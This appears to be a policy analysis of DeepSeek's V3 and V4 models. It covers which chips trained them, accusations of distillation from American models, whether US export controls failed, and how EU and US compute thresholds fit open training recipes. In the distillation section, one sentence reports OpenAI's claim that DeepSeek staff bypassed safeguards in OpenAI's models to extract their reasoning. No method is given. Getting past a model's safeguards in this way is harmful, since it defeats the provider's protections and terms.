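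Another possible clue in the design is that DeepSeek removed V3's limit on the number of servers each token could go to when it built V4. Faster connections between chips would make the extra traffic manageable, and both Huawei and Nvidia now sell systems that connect many more chips at high speed. But better software could have the same effect. Xu and colleagues found that communication within the mixture-of-experts layers took less time than calculation, so the two could overlap and communication would add almost no time, even on slower links.

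### Blackwell chips and Huawei chips

Two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The United States does not allow Nvidia to ship Blackwell chips to China. According to the Deccan Herald, the official believed the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew and did not explain how DeepSeek got them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The official was presumably talking about V4, though the article does not name the model and the official expected its release as soon as the following week.

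The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. V4's report omits the hardware, which is consistent with that prediction, but DeepSeek could have had other reasons for the omission. It may have wanted to avoid another year of argument about its chips, or to keep useful information from competitors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Since the official expected the evidence to be missing, its absence is at most weak evidence for the accusation. The claim has to rest on the government's information, which the public has not seen.

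Huawei gave a different account hours after the release, saying that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei sells AI chips and benefits from being associated with China's best-known model. "Part" could mean most of the pretraining or a few days of fine-tuning, and the statement does not cover V4-Pro. Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. Both accounts could be correct if DeepSeek used Nvidia Blackwells for one version or stage and Huawei's chips for another.

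*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to further train DeepSeek's finished V4 models to solve problems in operations research, such as scheduling and transport planning. The paper could be mistaken for proof that V4 was developed on Huawei hardware, but it isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for the original training.

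The paper is better evidence of what Huawei's chips can do. With open-source software, the institute's team reached only 11.67% utilisation on V4-Pro, and the chips spent about half their working time on communication. After much optimisation, the team reached 34.22%, close to V3's figure on H800s. So by mid-2026 a skilled team could train a model of this size on Ascend chips with reasonable efficiency, at least for a post-training run. The low initial figure suggests that good software for this was not yet public. DeepSeek may have had better tools of its own in 2025, when it was presumably preparing V4, but the paper contains no evidence either way.

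### Other companies' models as an ingredient

A developer can omit data from its account as easily as chips. The most disputed omission is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did for V3. For V4, Xu and colleagues trained more than ten specialist models to act as teachers. DeepSeek is accused of also using the models of American competitors, whose terms restrict this.

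DeepSeek has said little about whether its models learned from the output of other AI models. According to Scientific American, the team told referees during the R1 paper's review at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-generated text was there. For V4, the company says it filtered mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data.

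The V4 model card does not make clear which language model, if any, helped produce the question-and-answer pairs for the later stages of training. DeepSeek states that these pairs "are produced by our research team", and that a small portion may be based on what users typed. The same passage says that people may write or label the pairs "manually or automatically", and automatic production usually involves a language model. The V4 technical report says external models were included "strictly for evaluation purposes", but this appears in the caption to one coding benchmark, which compares V4 with several Claude models, and is not a general denial of distillation.

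The accusations have broadened. According to CTech, the House committee's April 2025 report cited OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. The official who spoke about Blackwell chips said the new model had probably relied on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

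Distillation differs from the chip dispute because, if DeepSeek queried an American company's model, that company has records of the accounts and the questions. It can search them for patterns that no outsider could see, such as thousands of similar requests for step-by-step reasoning. But the company is also a competitor with an interest in the result, and its records cannot show whether DeepSeek trained on the answers or which model it used them for.

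The University of Virginia analysts thought distillation was likely, mainly because the incentive was strong and the methods were widely available. They argued that without distillation, a developer has to pay people to write realistic prompts and judge the answers. That argument is weaker now, because Xu and colleagues report that V4 learned to grade its own answers with only a small set of human judgements. If that is accurate, DeepSeek had found another way to avoid most of the expense.

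The analysts also proposed that researchers distil several known models into newly pretrained ones, look for linguistic habits that the students had picked up from their teachers, and check a suspect model for the same habits. One difficulty is that the web contains a lot of text by ChatGPT, so a model trained on it could acquire ChatGPT's habits without deliberate distillation. Another is that a developer may use the stronger model only to grade the weaker one's answers, which is how the Deccan Herald describes distillation. The student would then learn from the teacher's judgements and might never be trained on its prose. The analysts thought that certainty was most likely impossible.

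The analysts thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had stolen another company's model weights outright. The files are enormous, and the analysts knew of no secondary signs of a theft, but they could not rule one out.

### How much distillation could explain

Distillation could not have supplied most of what DeepSeek's models learned from, because V3's post-training, where a competitor's answers would be most useful, took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours. But a training stage's share of computing time is a poor guide to its effect on ability. R1's training took far less computing time than V3's, yet it produced a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1.

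The *SLAI T-Rex* results also show how much a small dataset can improve a model. Further training on specialised text, followed by fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, raised V4-Flash's average score on four operations research tests from 60.5% to 71.8%. This was not distillation from a stronger competitor, because the institute's team generated the examples largely with the model it was training, then filtered them for quality. The gain was also in one narrow field. Still, a few hundred thousand good answers from a leading model might help a developer a great deal.

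There is also evidence that DeepSeek could have trained R1 without OpenAI's outputs. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told *Nature* that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that reinforcement learning alone could achieve very high performance. He could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's outputs, but thought its training method was probably good enough not to need them.

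Xu and colleagues put V4's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models, a delay that would be expected whether DeepSeek was copying them or was simply a little slower. However, V4-Pro achieved a competitive programming rating of 3,206, against 3,168 for GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's system for formal mathematics earned full marks on the 2025 Putnam competition. A model that only imitated its teachers would not be expected to overtake them, so DeepSeek's own training must account for some of V4's ability.

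In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only DeepSeek is in a position to do.

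The uncertainty limits what a reader can infer from the published computing time, even if the reported GPU-hours are correct. If V3 or V4 depended on a stronger model's answers, some of the compute behind its ability was used to train that other model. A developer without access to such a model might need considerably more compute to reach the same level.

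## What the H800 disclosure showed about export controls

If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it probably did, then a Chinese company built a strong model while complying with American export rules. Some commentators concluded that the rules had failed. Their argument has four steps:

1. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the rules allowed.
2. V3 matched the leading American models.
3. The controls therefore did not hold China back.
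4. The United States should therefore drop them.

Few critics wrote out all four steps. An analyst writing for the Hinrich Foundation (2025) accepted that DeepSeek had used compliant technology and matched the best American models, but asked Washington only to go "beyond tech denial" by making innovation cheaper at home and gaining more allies abroad. The Internet Governance Project (2025) came closest to the fourth step. It doubted that American businesses gained from losing one of the world's biggest markets, and complained that the government was responding to a failed policy with more of the same.

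### Chips the rules allowed

DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, but it trained V3 on a stockpile it could no longer legally add to. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, dates the training to November and December 2024, about a year after the US government stopped sales of the H800 to China.

The H800 was also barely restricted. The fullest account, Allen's March 2025 CSIS report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China, because the legal chips were good enough. By early 2024, after the U.S. government had banned sales of both to China, smugglers were moving H100s in large numbers. Participants in eight smuggling networks showed journalists evidence of deals worth more than $100 million each.

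This is good evidence that the October 2022 rule had little effect on what Chinese companies could train and that the October 2023 rule had more, because buyers don't pay smugglers for chips they can order from the manufacturer. It also shows that some restricted chips still reached China after the later rule.

V3 is a test of the export controls only if they kept something important from DeepSeek, and the closer the H800 was to the H100, the less they withheld. RAND and CSIS both defend the controls on this ground, arguing that V3 showed the first rule was badly drawn, which officials already knew, and is not evidence that a better rule would fail. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly concluded that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and delays in the rules.

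RAND argues that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly. With the same number of chips and the same utilisation, pretraining would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. DeepSeek could have kept to the original schedule with about 14,000 H20s, and SemiAnalysis puts its total at 30,000. An earlier, well-designed rule would have made V3 much more expensive to train, but probably wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek from training it.

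### How close DeepSeek came

The second step is a modest exaggeration. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at practical programming. Allen told Congress that DeepSeek's January 2025 models were comparable to the best American ones from the previous summer.

R1 gives the critics a stronger case. Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that R1 was the first model to match OpenAI's o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek had an initial version only a couple of months after OpenAI released o1, and that Chinese companies had previously taken far longer to catch up. If the controls were working, one would expect the time needed to catch up to grow.

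Amodei argued that R1 appeared at an unusual moment. Companies had just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and were still spending very little on it, so anyone with a strong pretrained model could get large gains cheaply. DeepSeek later published R1's cost, which fit this account well. Amodei expected the opportunity to disappear as companies increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

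Comparisons between released models also leave out any capabilities the American companies had not released. Heim and Huang warned in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic and OpenAI had significant private capabilities. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1. A fair version of the second step would be that DeepSeek was several months behind, much closer than some observers had expected after more than two years of controls.

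### The case that scarcity helped

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress. Engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to conserve it, but DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by adding more of the best chips, so they looked for efficient methods. Brookings expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it plentiful computing power as well as the habits it learned when chips were scarce.

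The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) agreed that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" and spurred innovations that would help Chinese firms challenge American technology oligopolies. Carnegie called DeepSeek's efficiency a likely "knock-on effect" of the controls. The Diplomat (2025) added that without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied the American strategy of massive capital investment.

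Critics who say the controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to innovate cannot consistently say that the controls also had no effect, because their argument assumes that the controls made chips scarce. Defenders of the controls have a similar difficulty when they say both that the H800 is nearly as good as the H100 and that the controls were DeepSeek's greatest problem. They can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing between the two rules, since DeepSeek could buy H800s under the first but could not replace them under the second.

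V3's engineering gives the scarcity argument some support. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slowed links, so the controls influenced its methods. But avoiding it mostly recovered speed that a company with H100s would not have lost. The larger saving over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation but adds traffic between chips. A shortage of chips could have pushed DeepSeek towards this design, but the H800's slow links would have been a reason to avoid it.

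CSIS replies that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency because it had a huge financial incentive to do so. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had been obsessed with fast computing since before the controls, because milliseconds matter in algorithmic trading. RAND adds that if having less computing power produced better innovation, small startups would lead the field. This reply is weaker, because Brookings does not claim that less computing power is always better. A company with 10,000 A100s and a shortage of newer chips may have had both enough computing power to experiment and a reason to economise.

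Heim and Huang argue that developers find efficient methods by trial and error, which itself takes a lot of computing power, so a company may need many chips to learn how to use fewer. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the controls began. On this account, its efficiency came partly from work done when chips were not scarce, and a company starting under the later rules would find it harder to do the same.

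### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei treats V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. RAND's figures imply about the same rate, with better algorithms halving the computing power needed every eight months and hardware performance per dollar doubling every two years.

From this trend, Amodei expected that by January 2025 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o would cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, so even a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have fit the trend.

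Dario Amodei's calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months. V3's final run cost perhaps a fifth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which is ahead of the trend unless V3 was weaker by about as much as Amodei says. His judgement rested partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders can't check. Still, the plausible range runs from on trend to perhaps twice the reduction the trend predicts, far less than the collapse in costs that many people imagined.

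Even if Amodei is right about V3's cost, this does not show that the controls were working. The critics describe something close to what he does, a Chinese company on the same cost curve as its American rivals two years after the first rule. Amodei largely accepts this, writing that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American AI companies. He put its reported 50,000 Hopper chips within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had.

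He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he defended the controls because he thought smuggling on that scale would be very hard to hide. He did not think they were ever meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, so it does not test whether the controls work at the larger scale.

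### Whether efficiency favours the company with more chips

Amodei also argues that efficiency makes chips more valuable, because companies spend what they save on training better models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares computing power to fuel, arguing that large oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had made cars go ten times farther on the same petrol.

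Heim and Huang distinguish two effects of a more efficient method. Smaller developers can reach a level of ability they previously could not afford (the access effect), and developers with more chips can use the same method to build better models (the performance effect).

Amodei's illustrative numbers help show how the two interact. Suppose a $1 million model can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that makes all training ten times more efficient would take a company spending $1 million from 20% to 40%, and a company spending $10 million from 40% to 60%. The richer company's lead is still 20 points, but the poorer company can now do what only the richer one could do before.

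The value of the controls therefore depends on their purpose. If the United States wants to stay ahead, efficiency gains that reach everyone don't reduce the advantage of having more chips. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of China's reach, a fourfold annual fall in cost will make any fixed limit on chips ineffective fairly quickly. Amodei and CSIS mostly defend the controls as a way to stay ahead.

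This reasoning assumes that efficient methods spread, and DeepSeek's did because it published them. CSIS reported that American companies were already adapting its techniques. Those companies publish little about their own methods, so they gain more from the exchange. This is a serious problem for Brookings' prediction, because Chinese companies can combine cheap domestic chips with uniquely efficient methods only if they stop explaining those methods to their competitors.

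### What DeepSeek would have built with more chips

The third step is a claim about what would have happened without the controls. V3 shows what DeepSeek achieved under them, but the critics also have to show that it would have achieved no more with unlimited H100s. CSIS thinks that without the controls, China might already have been ahead of the United States. It notes that before they were imposed, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as their American counterparts, producing more AI patents and publishing nearly as many highly cited papers.

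The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview, which CSIS quotes, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this nine months after the stricter rule and five months before V3's release. Liang knew the company's plans, and it is hard to see how he could have thought the controls were helping. A Chinese chief executive might want to blame foreign restrictions for his company being behind, but at the time Liang had no success to explain away and no argument about V3 to influence.

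Another remark by Liang, which people sometimes make too much of, described a disadvantage in know-how as well as hardware. CSIS reports him as saying that Chinese companies must use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to the H800. But in the version that Heim and Huang quote, half of the fourfold figure comes from a gap in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text, which depends on data and methods rather than the links between chips. DeepSeek seems to have removed much of the disadvantage by the time it trained V3.

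DeepSeek's use of 2,048 chips to train V3 also does not show that the company was short of chips. If it had tens of thousands of others, it could have trained a larger model and chose not to, perhaps because it needed them for experiments and for answering users. In that case, a shortage would have limited how many ideas DeepSeek could test or how many customers it could serve, and its training figures include neither.

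### Training a model or serving its users

Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60% to 80% of their computing power on running models for users rather than training them. Running models also produces text for training later ones. They argue that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Ball similarly argues that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score, and that the economic and military benefits of AI come from running a model for millions of people.

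DeepSeek's difficulties after R1's release fit this view. The company had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely, given how quickly the number of users had grown. The evidence isn't conclusive, because better-supplied American companies have also had to restrict access during surges in demand, and DeepSeek soon reopened registration.

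Defending the controls as a limit on serving users risks adjusting the goal to fit the result. The 2022 rule limited the speed of links between chips, so the government evidently did hope to hold back training. Until 2025, the rules also allowed sales of the H20, which is well suited to serving users. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million of them to China in 2024, according to CSIS. If serving users was the main bottleneck, the government was allowing sales of a chip that eased it.

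The controls also affect how many chips American companies can buy. CSIS argues that Nvidia could sell every chip its supplier could make, so each one sold in China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. The additional supply for those customers would be a benefit even if Chinese developers lost nothing. The argument is also a good reply to Brookings' concern about lost American sales, at least while demand exceeds supply.

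### Why failure would not settle the policy

Even if the controls had failed completely, that would not mean the United States should drop them, because it could improve them instead. Critics find this argument frustrating. The Internet Governance Project quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive, as saying that DeepSeek could not have trained its model without black-market chips and the weaker chips that Washington had allowed. It objects that he took this as a reason for tighter controls. No evidence could count against the controls if a weak Chinese model shows that they work and a strong one shows that they need tightening.

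The objection has some force, but the defenders did make a prediction. Export controls take years to have their full effect because companies keep using chips they already own. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated that developing a new generation of chips and delivering it to users takes two to three years, and noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were only just reaching American data centres. Heim and Huang expected Chinese companies to struggle when they had to replace or expand their pre-2023 data centres. On this reasoning, the gap between the two countries should have widened in 2025 and 2026.

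DeepSeek's V4 does not fit this prediction well, because estimates of DeepSeek's lag give no sign of a widening gap. In April 2026 the company estimated that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models. Amodei had estimated seven to ten months for V3. These estimates come from competing companies and measure different things, and V4 may also have benefited from distillation or illegally obtained Blackwells.

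A better argument for dropping the controls would be that the government runs them badly. CSIS, which supports the controls, says the worst policy is to regulate aggressively while leaving large loopholes and enforcing weakly, because the country then bears nearly all the drawbacks and gets none of the benefits. It thinks much of Washington's policy fits this description, and the long delay in restricting the H800 is one example. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the controls, had fewer than 600 employees to police trade worth trillions of dollars. V3 supports this argument because DeepSeek bought its chips during the delay. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a separate CSIS commentary, takes a middle position, that the controls "must be rethought" but will still limit how far China's AI industry can grow.

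### Who gains from each reading

Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". It had a commercial interest in saying so, since it would suffer if DeepSeek had used smuggled chips and would benefit if people decided that the controls were pointless. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one quarter from selling the H200 and related chips in China.

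Anthropic would gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but Amodei says his concern is national security and that he does not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, and says the donors did not influence its article. All four companies buy huge numbers of chips, so it isn't obvious which policy would suit them best. Heim co-wrote both the RAND commentary and the ChinaTalk article, so the controls have fewer separate supporters than they appear to have.

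### The H20 and H200 decisions

In early 2025, RAND, Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation asked the government to restrict the H20. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it that April, then reversed course in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for licences.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 is a better chip than the H100, which the first export rule had kept out of China three years earlier. The two calculate equally fast, but the H200 has more memory.

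On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). According to Inquisitr, the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and AMD's equivalent. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies.

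Those figures are for chips approved for export, which the records still described as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's $2.4 billion suggests that sales later picked up, but at an assumed $30,000 a chip that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. One industry analyst attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised imports.

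Amodei thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, but the government licensed nearly that many for export in six months. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, Chinese companies would have received enough for about 430 clusters the size of the one that trained V3. A strong Chinese model trained on licensed H200s would not be evidence that the controls can't work, for the same reason that V3 wasn't.

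### The remote-access rule and Moonshot's forecast

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation both described this weakness in January 2025, and the US government acted on it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The law firm adds that most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too.

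The rule sets its limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, almost three times the limit. A Chinese company could no longer rent a cluster like that from an overseas data centre unless the exporter had a licence.

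Chinese developers apparently expect tighter US limits on chip access to hurt them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who say that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a similarly bleak account of the industry's prospects.

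Moonshot's expectation is the most direct evidence so far against the third step, because it comes from a developer that would be harmed. It is still a forecast, it assumes a complete loss of access, and companies that oppose a rule have reason to emphasise the damage. It also suggests that Moonshot had been getting much of its computing power from abroad. If other Chinese developers did the same, their models up to late 2026 were developed under controls they could partly avoid, and the first real test of tighter controls is only beginning.

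The same article offers some support for the scarcity argument. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, is late with its next flagship model, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times larger. If that is true, a company short of resources has again found a more efficient method, although it would still prefer the larger model.

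### Whether the disclosure influenced officials

DeepSeek's H800 figures reached Congress. Allen, testifying as an outside expert speaking for himself, quoted them and argued that the export controls were still worth having. Representative Moolenaar used the same GPU-hour figures in his letter accusing Nvidia of undermining the controls.

The disclosure's influence on the rules themselves is much harder to find. The government banned the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek published its V3 report, so officials did not need the report to discover that loophole. The H20 restriction of April 2025 came soon after analysts had used DeepSeek to argue for it, which makes some influence likely but does not establish it. The H200 decision went against those analysts' advice. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department delayed adding DeepSeek to its list of restricted companies, and two people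 familiar with the matter linked the delay to the administration wanting to avoid more tension with Beijing.

BIS (2026) says the remote-access rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Its announcement does not mention DeepSeek. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in 2024, when most of its members had probably not heard of DeepSeek.

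## Setting compute thresholds from open recipes

Compute thresholds apply to the models a developer trains, unlike export controls, which limit the chips it can buy. A legislator choosing a threshold needs to know roughly how much compute it takes to train a model with worrying abilities, and the most reliable figures come from open recipes.

### The numbers in the laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. American laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California kept the threshold in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The California law's heaviest duties apply only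 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could exceed the compute threshold and still avoid them.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model distilled from a frontier model can count as a frontier model even if its own training took much less compute. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, this rule applied only if the computing cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of $5.576 million is close to that figure, but the similarity is not evidence that the legislators had DeepSeek in mind.

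The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker complained in 2024 that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific justification. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning. They think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

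### Where the open recipes fall

The table applies the rule of thumb to six models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (main phase) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

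Under its compute threshold, the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk for Llama 3.1 405B but not for DeepSeek-V3. That order is backwards, because DeepSeek-V3 did better on the hardest benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would capture V3, but it would also capture Apertus, which is less capable despite its 15 trillion training tokens. It would still miss V4-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, that model is comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when it can think at length.

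The American threshold has a different problem. None of these recipes reaches 10^26 operations, so none can show what a model trained with that much compute can do. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, comes closest at 38% of the threshold.

### The Commission's two observations

By spring 2025 the Commission was discussing whether to change its compute threshold. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave two reasons. Many models had probably passed the threshold, and DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

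These two facts support opposite changes to the threshold. If too many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission should raise it so that its staff can concentrate on the most powerful ones. If a developer can reach the frontier with a third of that compute, the Commission should lower it. An increase large enough to exempt older models like Llama 3.1 405B would leave efficient models like V3 even further below the threshold.

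Both problems get worse with time. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more models pass any fixed threshold. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

Regnier's second point was also a little generous to DeepSeek. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind those models. If he was right, V3 was arguably not a model the threshold should have covered. R1 is a better example because it came much closer to the best reasoning model available to the public.

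Regnier said the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of ability. The Commission can already designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria including its size, data and number of registered users. Out-Law thought the Commission would very probably consider DeepSeek for designation regardless of its compute.

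### What the Joint Research Centre's experts had to go on

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts how to apply the threshold. It published the study by Erben and colleagues with a note that the opinions were the authors' own. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, had already defended compute thresholds. Another, Jaime Sevilla, runs Epoch AI, which supplied much of the data.

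The authors acknowledge how little information they had. Several companies had released reasoning models by then, but the authors note in a footnote that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. For the other companies, they drew general lessons from limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees. They add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

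The shortage of information matters most when deciding what counts as training compute. The Act refers to a cumulative total, and its preamble counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward it. But modern training can involve many models that write examples, grade answers or act as teachers. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

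DeepMind published the training recipe for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for search and only about 10^11 for learning from the result. The search counts toward training compute because it depended on the program's current state, and including it makes the total more than 500 times larger than the learning alone.

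The authors' main example from language models is Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 405B. In a stage called direct preference optimisation, developers follow roughly these steps:

1. They collect answers to a set of prompts from their own model and from a pool of others.
2. A capable model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers, and the developers pair better answers with worse ones.
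3. They calculate how probable their own model considers each answer before the stage begins.
4. They train the model to favour the better answer in each pair, using the earlier probabilities as a reference.

Under the proposed test, the first two steps don't count because another developer could reuse the graded answers. The third counts because the probabilities are useful only for training this particular model, and the fourth counts because it is the training itself. The counted steps used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original model. These steps raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

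Erben and colleagues call that overall gain marginal, but warn that such methods can greatly improve specific abilities, including some relevant to systemic risk. A regulator who looked only at compute would see almost no change. The example is useful because the Allen Institute published every step, but it shows the proportions in only one nonprofit's recipe. A closed company might use far more compute on the same stage, and Erben and colleagues had no way to find out.

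The expert group's evidence on R1 turned out to be wrong. The group cited an Epoch AI estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went to post-training, and treated it as a possible sign that developers were moving compute to that stage. DeepSeek's own figures, published after the group's work had ended in June 2025, put the share at about 5% of the GPU-hours.

The correction weakens the evidence for a large shift of compute into post-training, but it also means that R1 gained its reasoning ability with even less compute than the authors believed, which makes total compute a poorer guide to ability. Under the study's proposal, developers could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. The authors based that allowance on the error in compute estimates, not on R1, but all of R1's reasoning training would fall within it.

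### The advice to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number the regulator could realistically evaluate. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but even the low end is more models than they think the regulator should take on.

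This advice draws very little on open recipes. The authors base it on a ranking of models by size and a judgement about the regulator's capacity, and they don't claim that models become dangerous at 10^26. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they prefer to raise it and have the Commission use its designation power to cover efficient models.

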